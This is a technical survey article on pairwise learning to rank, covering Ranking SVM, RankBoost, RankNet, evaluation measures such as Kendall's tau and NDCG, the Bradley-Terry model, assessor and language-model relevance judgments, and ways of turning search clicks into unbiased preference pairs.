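# Pairwise learning to rank, from Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet to language-model reward models

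## The ranking problem and how an order is measured

Pairwise learning to rank is a family of machine-learning methods for putting items in order. The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two items for the same query, user or prompt and a label showing which should rank higher. A program uses many such pairs to fit a scoring function, which gives each item a number, and sorting by that number produces a ranking. The best-known early methods, Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet, came out of research on web search and recommendation between the late 1990s and 2005. Developers of large language models later used the same approach to build reward models, which score a language model's response to a prompt and provide the signal for training that model further.

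Most of the vocabulary comes from web search. A user types a query, a fast, crude filter picks out candidate documents, and the learned ranker orders them. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet using data from a commercial search engine, with 17,004 queries and up to 1,000 candidates for each. It described every combination of query and document by a list of 569 numbers, called a feature vector. Many of these numbers were counts of matching words in the page's title, body, address and incoming links. The same page has a different feature vector for each query, because most features measure the match between the two.

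A scoring function turns the feature vector into a single number. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, and training sets the weights. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002), which presented Ranking SVM for search, uses a weighted sum. Its example features include the number of words that the query and document share and the page's PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to it. Documents are ranked only against others for the same query, so adding 10 to every score for one query doesn't change the order. The order of a pair depends only on the score difference d, the preferred item's score minus the other item's score, which is positive when the order is right.

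### Why score items one at a time

Since the data come as pairs, it might seem more natural to train a classifier that takes two documents and decides which is better. Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999) worked this idea out in full in *Learning to Order Things*. They had good reasons to start from comparisons. If someone opens the third message in an inbox first, it is reasonable to infer that it belonged above the first two, but hard to infer that it is urgent. Comparisons also make film ratings easier to use, because one viewer's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

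The method has two stages. The first learns a function PREF(u, v) between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 strongly recommends putting u above v. The second searches for the order that agrees best with these recommendations, where agreement is the sum of PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the order puts u above v.

The second stage is difficult because a pair classifier need not be transitive. It can rank u above v, v above w, and w above u, so that every order of the three items contradicts at least one pairwise preference. With hundreds of items and many overlapping cycles, the ordering method has to choose which preferences to violate. Cohen and his co-authors proved that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items. The result holds even when PREF is a weighted average of simple rankings that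 sort items into three levels.

They offered a greedy approximation instead. It scores each item by adding up the preferences in its favour and subtracting those against it, puts the item with the highest total first, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining items. This always achieves at least half the agreement of the best order. An improved version, which first separates groups of items whose preferences form cycles, came within about 5 percent of the optimum on random problems small enough to check by brute force. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Ailon and Mohri (2007) pointed out in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, a random order can get half the pairs right when items are simply good or bad.

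The other objection is that comparing every pair is slow. A thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs, whereas a scoring function needs a thousand evaluations and a sort. Burges and his co-authors considered evaluating a model on pairs "prohibitively slow for many applications". Ailon and Mohri later used the classifier as the comparison step in QuickSort, which cuts the expected number of calls from the order of n² to the order of n log n. For a thousand candidates, that is still roughly ten times the work of scoring each one.

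A scoring function avoids the cycles because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) used a scoring function for RankBoost in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*. The feedback RankBoost learns from may contain contradictory pairs, but its output is one real number per item. A scoring function therefore cannot reproduce a genuine cycle in people's preferences, which is usually a small loss for a search engine because it has to return a list anyway.

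### Pairwise error and Kendall's tau

The most direct way to grade a scoring function is to measure its pairwise error, the share of preference pairs it puts in the wrong order. Freund and his co-authors weight the pairs, so that some can matter more than others, and count a tie as a mistake.

Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two orders, carries the same information on a different scale. Take two rankings of m items without ties. Call a pair concordant if both rankings order it the same way and discordant if they disagree, and let P and Q be the numbers of each. Then

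tau = (P − Q) / (P + Q) = 1 − 2Q / [m(m − 1)/2].

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Joachims gives an example with five documents, where the target order is d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 and the system returns d3, d2, d1, d4, d5. Three of the ten pairs are discordant: d1 with d2, d1 with d3, and d2 with d3. Tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and the pairwise error is 0.3.

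Joachims chose tau partly because it is related to older measures of search quality. If documents are only relevant or irrelevant, maximizing tau amounts to minimizing the average rank of the relevant ones. But tau gives every pair the same weight, regardless of its position in the list. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) shows a results list with thirteen pairwise errors. Moving the top relevant page down three places and a low-ranked relevant page up five reduces the errors to eleven, yet most users would find the new list worse because the first result is no longer relevant.

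### NDCG, which favours the top of the list

Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, builds in that preference for the top. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) observes that a highly relevant document is worth more to a searcher than a marginal one, and that any document is worth less the further down it appears, because the searcher is less likely to reach it. The paper therefore divides each document's relevance grade by the logarithm of its rank and adds up the results. The logarithm grows slowly, so with base 2, a document at rank 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value.

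Later work on learning to rank commonly uses a variant that rewards top grades more steeply. In the form Burges gives, with l(i) as the grade of the document at rank i and T as the rank at which counting stops,

DCG@T = sum over i = 1 to T of (2^l(i) − 1) / log(1 + i)

NDCG@T = DCG@T divided by the largest DCG@T possible for that query.

The division puts the result between 0 and 1 and, in this version, makes the base of the logarithm irrelevant. Suppose the five documents in Joachims's example have grades 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their gains are 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what each document contributes in the ideal order, in the system's order from the example, and in another order that reverses the bottom three documents instead of the top three.

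| Rank | Discount, 1/log2(1 + rank) | Ideal order | Top three reversed | Bottom three reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | d1: 15.00 | d3: 3.00 | d1: 15.00 |
| 2 | 0.631 | d2: 4.42 | d2: 4.42 | d2: 4.42 |
| 3 | 0.500 | d3: 1.50 | d1: 7.50 | d5: 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.431 | d4: 0.43 | d4: 0.43 | d4: 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.387 | d5: 0.00 | d5: 0.00 | d3: 1.16 |
| DCG | | 21.35 | 15.35 | 21.01 |
| NDCG | | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
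| Kendall's tau | | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both faulty orders have three discordant pairs and the same tau. NDCG hardly notices the one and penalizes the other heavily.

Absolute values of NDCG can be misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that, without a cut-off, NDCG with a logarithmic discount tends to 1 as the list grows, whatever the scoring function. It also shows that the measure can still consistently distinguish a better ranker from a worse one, so systems can be compared even when their scores are close. In practice, evaluators usually score only the top of the list. Burges and his co-authors stopped at rank 15, a little beyond what most users look at first.

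### The Bradley-Terry model

Both measures take the correct order as given, but people who compare two things often disagree. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled this disagreement in 1927. He proposed that each item produces a sensation of some true strength plus normally distributed random noise, and that a person prefers whichever item feels stronger. Ernst Zermelo published a slightly different formula a year later, in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's formula independently in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

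Bradley's interest came from taste tests. There is no natural scale for flavour, and tasters tire quickly, so it is easier to give them two samples at a time, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains. The model gives each item i a positive worth π(i) and sets

P(i preferred to j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

Writing s(i) for the natural logarithm of the worth turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))),

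a logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a growing difference pushes it towards certainty. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace how the formula follows from quite different starting points. One of them keeps Thurstone's set-up and changes the noise: if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, his normal model results, and if it is the strongest of them, Bradley-Terry does. Fitted to real data, the two usually give very similar answers.

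Bradley works through a test of four versions of a food product with 372 comparisons in all. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model gives the second version a probability of 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108), or about 0.83, of being preferred to the first. Tasters chose the second in 112 of 140 comparisons, which is 0.80. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still predicts a probability of 0.62 in favour of the third, because both were compared with the other two.

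Filling gaps this way depends on one scale being adequate for every judge. In a smaller test of roast pork from pigs on three diets, one judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Pooling their answers gives the first diet an intermediate worth that matches neither judge's preferences.

A search engine cannot fit a separate worth for every page and query, because new ones appear all the time. Learning to rank still uses the logistic function to convert a difference in scores into a probability, but it computes the scores from features, so the fitted function also applies to documents that no one has compared.

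### Why training replaces the count with a surrogate

Gradient descent cannot minimize pairwise error directly. It adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, but pairwise error changes only when two scores cross, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the preferred document scores 1.2 and the other 1.5. Raising the first score to 1.4 narrows the gap, but the pair is still in the wrong order, so the error count stays the same. NDCG has the same problem because it depends on the scores only through the sort. Exhaustive search is not a practical alternative, as Joachims notes that minimizing the number of discordant pairs is NP-hard even for a weighted sum of features.

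Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex substitute for the count. A typical pairwise surrogate is large when the score difference is strongly negative and shrinks steadily as the difference rises, so every small improvement lowers it. The hinge, exponential and logistic losses are the usual choices. If the loss is convex and the scoring function is a weighted sum, every local minimum of the training problem is also a global one. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, but the loss still has a gradient that training can follow.

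The scoring function that minimizes the surrogate loss may not minimize pairwise error. Suppose three judges rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, giving fifteen pairwise judgments. The order A, B, C contradicts four of them, the fewest possible. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing the logistic loss, gives a different order. At the best fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. Since the judges compared every pair equally often, the scores rank the items in the same order as their win totals, which are 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C. The order B, A, C contradicts five judgments. B ranks above A because all five judges preferred B to C, even though a majority preferred A to B.

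In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) showed that many common convex surrogates for pairwise data can miss the best achievable ranking even with unlimited data and little noise, although the same kinds of loss are reliable for ordinary yes-or-no classification. They propose combining many people's partial preferences for a query before training. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) links minimizing pairwise disagreement itself to a known NP-hard problem on graphs, and concludes that no polynomial-time surrogate method can always reach the optimum unless P = NP.

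Practitioners mostly accept the mismatch and monitor the measure they care about. Burges, for instance, describes training RankNet on the surrogate while using NDCG on held-out queries to decide when to stop.

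## Collecting judgments from assessors as grades or comparisons

A company that needs preference pairs for a search engine can pay people, known as assessors, to judge documents. Assessors can grade each document's relevance to a query, say from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent, or they can look at two documents side by side and choose the one that answers the query better. Grading n documents takes n judgments, and the company can then derive preference pairs from the grades. Comparing every document with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, but each judgment is already a preference pair.

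### How well assessors agree, and how fast they work

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, tested both methods on the same material. They took 51 queries from the logs of Microsoft's Live Search and collected the top five pages from each of three search engines, an average of 11.9 different pages per query. Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages used three interfaces. In the first, they labeled each page Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. In the second, they saw two pages and chose the better one. In the third, they could also call one page definitely better. Neither paired interface allowed a tie, though an assessor could mark a page as Bad and never see it again. Two people judged each query in each interface, and nobody saw the same query twice.

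The assessors often disagreed about labels. When one called a page Good, another chose Good 29 percent of the time and Fair 35 percent of the time. They agreed on about 76 percent of direct comparisons. To compare the two methods fairly, Carterette and his co-authors also derived preferences from the labels, choosing at random when two pages had the same label. The assessors agreed on only about 66 percent of these derived preferences.

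That gap depends partly on the assumption behind the coin toss, that two people forced to choose between equally labelled pages would agree half the time. Direct comparisons stayed significantly ahead when the researchers raised this figure to 70 percent, but fell behind above 80 percent. Agreement that high seems unlikely, since assessors agreed on 76 percent of all comparisons and pages with equal labels ought to be harder than average to separate.

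Assessors were much less consistent about the strength of a preference. When one assessor pressed the "definitely" button for a page, the other did the same at most a quarter of the time.

Assessors took a median of 2.87 seconds to compare two pages and 6.33 seconds to label one. Comparisons were faster partly because the interface kept the preferred page on screen and replaced the other, so the assessor had usually read one of the two already. But even when a page was appearing for the first time, a comparison took only 3.89 seconds. Comparing every pair would still take longer than labelling every page, though. At these speeds, labelling 15 pages takes about a minute and a half, while comparing all 105 pairs takes five minutes.

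### How grades become pairs

A program turns labels into training data by pairing each document with every lower-labelled document for the same query. Suppose a query has 2 excellent, 3 good and 5 poor documents. Pairing excellent with good documents gives 2 × 3 = 6 preference pairs, excellent with poor gives 2 × 5 = 10, and good with poor gives 3 × 5 = 15, for a total of 31.

Ten documents form 45 pairs, but the grades order only 31 of them. The other 14 are ties, including the pair of excellent documents, whose order may matter most to the user. An assessor could have ordered those two by comparing them directly.

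Converting grades to pairs also discards the size of the gap between them, so excellent over poor counts the same as excellent over good. That gap helps indicate how reliable a pair is. In *Here or There*, when one assessor labelled a page Excellent, another labelled it Bad only 1 percent of the time, but when one labelled a page Good, another was more likely to label it Fair than Good. Pairs built from neighbouring labels are therefore much noisier than pairs built from distant ones, but both count equally in training unless someone weights them.

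Kira Radinsky and Nir Ailon named this practice the "IR (information retrieval) detour" in 2011. They called its validity "questionable" after experiments with human subjects, according to *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020).

Queries with many documents also dominate training if the loss is simply summed over pairs. A query with 20 excellent, 30 good and 50 poor documents has ten times as many documents as the example above but a hundred times as many pairs (3,100), so it counts as much as a hundred queries like that one. The number of pairs also depends on the mix of labels. One excellent document and nine poor ones give only 9 pairs, and ten documents with the same label give none. Dividing the weight of each pair by the number of pairs for its query gives every query that has any pairs the same total weight.

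### Making fewer comparisons

Having assessors compare every pair in a long list would be impractical, but transitivity lets them skip many pairs. If an assessor prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C can be inferred, provided that people are consistent. Carterette and colleagues checked every set of three pages and found that this inference held more than 99 percent of the time. Sorting n documents then takes on the order of n log n comparisons. The Bad button saves further comparisons, since any acceptable page beats a bad one. For 15 pages, the two shortcuts cut the number of comparisons from 105 to about 40. At the median speed, these take just under two minutes, which is not far from the time needed for labels.

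Choosing pairs adaptively reduces the number of comparisons further when the aim is to find out which of two search engines is better. If both engines place A above B, the assessor's opinion of that pair cannot separate them, so the assessor first judges the pairs whose answers would change the comparison most. Judging stops when no possible set of remaining answers could reverse the result. This brought the average down to about n comparisons per query, the same number as for labels. According to the paper, though, someone who needs the full set of judgments to train a ranker may not want to stop early.

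In *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle released direct comparisons for part of LETOR, a public dataset for learning to rank.

Clarke and his co-authors combined the two protocols by grading everything and then comparing only the best. They used passages from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, whose 2019 track on conversational assistants had 29,350 graded passages for 173 questions. The grades left many of the best passages tied. For a question about which foods are high in iron, 55 passages had the highest of five grades, though one lists nine kinds of food and another only mentions iron among the nutrients in broccolini.

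Grading narrowed the pool to 2,673 passages. Crowd workers then compared each passage with seven or eight others chosen at random, and the researchers dropped any that failed to win a majority. They repeated this until each question had nine passages or fewer, had workers compare all the remaining pairs, and kept the five passages with the most wins. This took 15,349 comparisons, about half the number of judgments in the original grading, and cost $3,880. The researchers estimated that a knockout tournament with reliable, dedicated assessors would add at most 5,429 comparisons, or 18.5 percent of the original number of judgments.

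Comparing good passages was slow. The three researchers spent nearly 40 hours on 3,743 comparisons of their own, or about 38 seconds each, more than ten times the median time in *Here or There*. Agreeing on the best passage was also harder. The researchers' choice matched the crowd's for only 36 percent of questions, although it was among the crowd's top five for 82 percent. The initial grading probably discarded some good answers, since nearly a third of the crowd's first choices came from below the top grade for that question.

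Even so, the extra judgments changed how some systems compared. One system used BERT, an early language model, to reorder its passages. It beat a traditional system by 15 percent on NDCG@3, calculated from the grades, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Clarke and colleagues instead measured how closely each system matched an ideal ranking with the crowd's five favourites at the top, the lead was 97 percent and highly significant.

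### Language models as assessors

A language model can grade candidates or compare them, and it makes large numbers of comparisons practical. In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to build a test of mathematical search with 1,000 query problems and 150 candidates for each. Comparing every pair of candidates would take 11,175 judgments per query, so they ran a 20-round tournament that needs only 1,500. In each round, candidates meet opponents with a similar number of wins. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and rescaled its scores to a range of 0 to 5.

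Such scores are relative to the other candidates. As Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge, the top candidate may be very useful for one query and only the best of a weak set for another. Grades avoid this problem in principle because each grade has the same definition for every query.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, compared the protocols using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assessor and human grades as the reference. For each comparison they asked the model twice, with the documents in both orders, and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted. They sampled pairs so that the number of comparisons grew in proportion to the number of documents. Comparisons agreed best with the human order, placing a query's best documents above its irrelevant ones 91 percent of the time, against 79 percent for grades. When the best documents were paired with acceptable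 ones, a harder task, comparisons were right 71 percent of the time. Relevant-or-not labels tied on 77 percent of those harder pairs.

The result changed when the researchers used the judgments to rank whole search systems. The table gives Kendall's tau between the system rankings from GPT-4o's judgments and those from human grades, for three years of TREC data.

| GPT-4o's judgments | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
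|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Grades from 0 to 3 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Comparisons | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

For comparison, two independent sets of human labels gave a tau of about 0.90 in an older TREC test. Arabzadeh and Clarke note that the reference ranking comes from grades, which may favour the methods that imitate grading. A high tau is also weaker evidence that labels are good for training than that they are good for testing, because a ranker trained on pairs learns from individual judgments, while errors on single queries can cancel out in a test that averages over many. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which model and human judgments ranked systems similarly overall but agreed less on individual topics.

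Grading and comparison each have characteristic errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models as graders of TREC passages. The models graded 45 to 67 percent of passages higher than human assessors had, and only 5 to 12 percent lower. They mostly moved irrelevant passages into the middle of the scale, where they tie with passages that belong there. A uniform increase would do less harm to pairs derived from the grades, because it would leave the order unchanged. The wording of a passage could also mislead some of the models. One usually graded an irrelevant passage as perfectly relevant when the query was pasted at its start.

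In comparisons, the same models reversed their answer in 24 to 45 percent of pairs when the two passages swapped places. When they gave the same answer both times, it was right 85 to 93 percent of the time. Asking twice and discarding the contradictions therefore gives fairly accurate judgments, but it doubles the number of queries and discards close pairs more often than easy ones. The models' stated probabilities can't replace the second question, because in about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs the model was more than 95 percent confident both times. Stronger models are now available, so these rates are a better guide to cheap models than to the best ones.

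Swapping the order does not help if the model favors an irrelevant feature of one of the items. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on chatbot responses, with Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters as judges. They had the response that a judge had ranked lower rewritten to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judge then changed its preference in about 35 percent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when it scored each response separately from 1 to 7. In another test, the judges assessed only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses did so equally well. Separate scores were equal in 85 to 93 percent of cases, whereas judges asked to compare the responses declared a tie in 2 to 7 percent, although the prompt allowed ties.

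Tripathi and colleagues conclude that absolute scores are more reliable for tasks such as following instructions. That is a good reason to prefer them when many pairs are close to equal, or when the system under test could learn to exploit the judge's preferences. But a coarse scale is stable partly because it ignores small differences, and some of those differences are real, as the ties among GPT-4o's relevant-or-not labels show. Their experiments also weaken the case for inferring some comparisons from others instead of collecting them, because two Llama models gave intransitive answers in 8 to 11 percent of cases. The rate was under 1 percent for the human assessors in *Here or There*, though the material was different.

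The wording of the prompt also affects a language model's judgments. For *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), Arabzadeh and Clarke tested 72 prompts, half written by researchers and half by language models. GPT-4o's comparisons matched the human order 85 percent of the time with the model-written prompts and 58 percent with the human-written ones. Arabzadeh and Clarke describe grading as the most sensitive to wording, but their figures show more variation for comparisons in five of six settings. The figures for grading and comparisons use different measures of agreement, so they don't show which protocol is more robust.

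In their benchmarking study, Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest using both protocols to find doubtful labels. A model would grade every document and also compare pairs of documents, and a person would then check the grades that conflict with the comparisons. Arabzadeh and Clarke have not yet tested the idea.

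## Turning search clicks into preference pairs

Many search engines, such as those serving a single library or company, cannot afford assessors, and few users volunteer ratings. Clicks cost almost nothing and come with every query. They are implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference inferred from behaviour rather than from a stated judgment, but it is hard to work out what a click means.

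Joachims argued that users scan roughly the first ten results and click on the most promising ones, however good or bad those are in absolute terms, so a click does not show that a result is relevant. The evidence came from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, which had three ranking formulas that differed substantially in quality when people judged them. If clicks marked relevance, the better formulas should have drawn clicks nearer the top. But over about 1,400 queries, the average ranks of the clicked results were 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, which are the same within the margins of error.

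### Reading a click as a comparison

A click suggests that the user preferred that result to the ones they passed over. In Joachims's example, someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top down, they saw result 2 and decided against it before clicking on result 3, so result 3 should rank above result 2. By the same reasoning, result 7 should rank above results 2, 4, 5 and 6.

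The rule pairs each clicked result with every unclicked result above it, which gives five preference pairs here. The click on result 1 adds none because no result is above it. The rule also doesn't rank the three clicked results against each other, and it leaves out results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen.

### What eye tracking showed

Whether the rule works depends on how people read a results page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase produced usable recordings of 29 people. Of the 16 people in the second phase, six saw Google's normal order, while the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for five and reversed the whole page for the other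 five. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the results by relevance.

Participants mostly read from the top. Before clicking on result 3, they had looked at result 2 in 83 percent of cases and at result 1 in 74 percent. They looked at the result just below a click about half the time. The assumption behind the rule is therefore roughly right, although the rule sometimes treats a result as rejected when the user never looked at it.

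Relevance clearly influenced the clicks. The mean rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed one, so people went further down the page when the good results were there. Position bias, the tendency to see and click higher results regardless of relevance, kept them from fully making up for the reversal. This bias was partly due to visibility, since only the first five or six results fit on the screen without scrolling.

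Another part is what the researchers call trust bias. Participants looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. When the judges considered the first result better, 19 searches led to a click on the first alone and one to a click on the second alone. When the judges considered the second better, the first still got more of these clicks, 5 to 2, and 10 to 7 in the swapped condition. The counts are small, but the difference between 19 to 1 and 5 to 2 is statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that people trusted Google to put the best result first.

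The study also found a quality bias. People lower their standards when the whole page is poor, so a click may mean only that a result looked better than the others. Results clicked in the reversed condition were less relevant on average. A 2007 follow-up by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, reported that the average position of a clicked result in the judges' ordering was 2.45 in the reversed condition and 2.10 in the normal one.

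### How often the pairs are right

The researchers tested Joachims's rule, which they call Click > Skip Above, and four alternatives. The table shows the pairs each rule extracts if the user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 in that order, and how often each rule's pairs agreed with the judges. For the first two columns of percentages, the judges saw only each result's title and summary. For the last column, they read the full pages, and the figures cover all three conditions of the second phase.

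| Strategy | Pairs extracted | Normal order, first phase | Reversed order | Full pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 3 over 2; 7 over 2, 4, 5, 6 | 80.8% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 7 over 2, 4, 5, 6 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| Click > Earlier Click | 3 over 1; 7 over 1, 3 | 67.2% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Click > Skip Previous | 3 over 2; 7 over 6 | 82.3% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
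| Click > No-Click Next | 1 over 2; 3 over 4; 7 over 8 | 84.1% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

Two judges agreed on 89.5 percent of pairs in the first phase and on 86.4 percent when they read full pages, so the original rule comes fairly close to what explicit judgments could achieve. The rule also remained accurate when the results were shown in reverse order. This makes sense because it produces a pair only when the user overrides the order on the screen, and it compares only results that were shown together.

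Click > No-Click Next has the highest accuracy in the normal order, but this is misleading because its pairs repeat Google's ranking, which is usually right. A user who blindly clicked the first result every time would still produce pairs that were 62.4 percent accurate. Click > Earlier Click assumes that later clicks are better informed. It was wrong more often than right in the reversed condition, but there were so few pairs that the margin of error is 27.5 points.

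### Query chains

Comparing results on one page doesn't help when none of them are good. People usually try again with different words, and participants in the second phase made 2.2 queries per question. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) used these sequences of queries as training data. For instance, people searching the Cornell library's website for the Lexis Nexis database often typed "Lexis Nexus" first. If someone then corrects the spelling and clicks on a result, that result should have ranked above the results for the misspelled query. These pairs apply to the misspelled query, so a ranker can learn to connect a page with words that don't appear on it.

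The 2007 follow-up measured how reliable such pairs are. When the earlier query received no click, Joachims and colleagues paired the result clicked later with the top two results of the earlier query. These pairs agreed with judgments of the full pages 84.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as two judges agreed with each other. Leaving a results page without clicking seems to be strong evidence against the results on it. When the earlier query did receive a click, they paired the later result with those skipped earlier, and these pairs were right only 68 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that people compare less accurately when one of the two lists is no longer visible.

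In the laboratory, the researchers knew which queries belonged together. For the library's logs, Radlinski and Joachims grouped queries that came from the same network address within half an hour. This grouping matched their hand labelling in 91.6 percent of cases. Grouping 9,949 queries into chains raised the number of preference pairs from 45,610 to 120,134, and a ranker trained on the larger set beat one trained on the smaller set in a live test.

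### Why reversing the list satisfies every pair

The extraction rule has a serious flaw. Every pair it produces ranks a result above one that appeared higher on the page, so reversing the order of the results satisfies every pair. For example, clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 produce five pairs, which rank 3 above 2, and 7 above 2, 4, 5 and 6. Reversing the page would satisfy all five and reduce the pairwise error to zero. Radlinski and Joachims point out in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that this holds for any set of pairs collected this way.

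Accuracy of around 80 percent does not prevent this, because it describes only the pairs that the rule can produce. Suppose 100 people see result A directly above result B. Seventy click on A and stop, 20 skip A and click on B, and 10 click on nothing. The rule produces no pair when a user clicks on the higher result and stops, so the training data contains only 20 pairs, all of which put B first, although most users preferred A.

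One remedy is to add constraints that favour the existing order. For each clicked result, Joachims added 50 pairs placing it above other candidates chosen at random, which kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims gave each document 28 features that record whether it was in the original ranking's top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top 100, and required each feature's weight to be at least a fixed positive minimum. The original first result has all 28 features and the hundredth has only one, so a document can move up only if the clicks provide enough evidence to outweigh this difference. These constraints stop the learned ranking from reversing the original order, but the designer must choose how strong to make them, and the click pairs are as biased as before.

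### Swapping neighbouring results at random

Another remedy is to change the order in which users see results. Radlinski and Joachims introduced one such method, FairPairs, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization*. The search engine randomly pairs either results 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or results 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. It then swaps the results in each pair with probability one half. A click on the lower result of a pair counts as a vote for it over the one above.

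Each result appears in the lower position equally often, so both face the same disadvantage. Suppose A appears just below B 1,000 times and gets 120 clicks, while B appears just below A 1,000 times and gets 80. The training data then contain 120 preferences for A and 80 for B, so ranking A first produces fewer errors. Radlinski and Joachims proved that, with enough such data, a learner that minimizes pairwise error will find the ideal ranking if one of its possible scoring functions produces it.

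The proof assumes that people click on a document because of its relevance, and don't skip it because they already know it. It also assumes that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. To check the second assumption, the researchers ran FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for academic papers, covering 44,399 queries. They also moved the fiftieth result into one of the top eight places, where they expected it to be usually worse than the other results. Users clicked on the lower position of a pair significantly less often when it held the fiftieth result. A weak result in the upper position also reduced clicks on the one below, perhaps because it made people give up, but this effect was much smaller.

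FairPairs barely affects the results users see, since no result moves more than one place. For the same reason, it never directly compares results that are far apart. A good document ranked 50th would collect preferences only over its neighbours, and only if someone scrolled that far, so the engine would also have to insert some low-ranked documents near the top.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

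Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, leave the results page alone and correct the clicks afterwards. They assume that people click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and that the chance of looking depends only on its rank k:

P(click) = p(k) × P(relevant)

Giving each click a weight of 1/p(k) cancels the first factor on average. Suppose 10 percent of users look at rank 10, as in the researchers' simulations. If 100 users would find the document there relevant, only ten see and click it. Each click has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so together they count as 100, as if everyone had looked. This technique is called inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the chance that a result is seen.

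The method then pairs each clicked result with every other candidate for the query, including those below it, so clicks can confirm the existing order as well as contradict it. In the example with A and B, suppose everyone looks at rank 1 and half look at rank 2. The 70 clicks on A give 70 pairs of weight 1 in its favour, and the 20 clicks on B give 20 pairs of weight 2, so the total weight favours A by 70 to 40.

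A small experiment is enough to estimate p(k). For seven days, on a search engine for scientific articles, the researchers swapped each query's top result with one at a random rank down to 21. If the same documents attract clicks 30 percent of the time at the top and 6 percent at rank 8, rank 8 has a fifth of the visibility of rank 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best ranking unchanged. The lowest estimate was about 0.12, which gives a weight of a little over 8.

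Large weights make the training data noisier, since a single stray click at rank 10 counts ten times. In simulations with little data, the uncorrected method did better than the weighted one. With more data, the weighted method approached the performance of a ranker trained on complete human labels, while the uncorrected method barely improved. The usual way to reduce the noise is to set a minimum value for p(k), which reintroduces some bias but limits the effect of any one click. In the simulations, overestimating p(k) for a rarely seen rank did little harm, but underestimating it could hurt performance.

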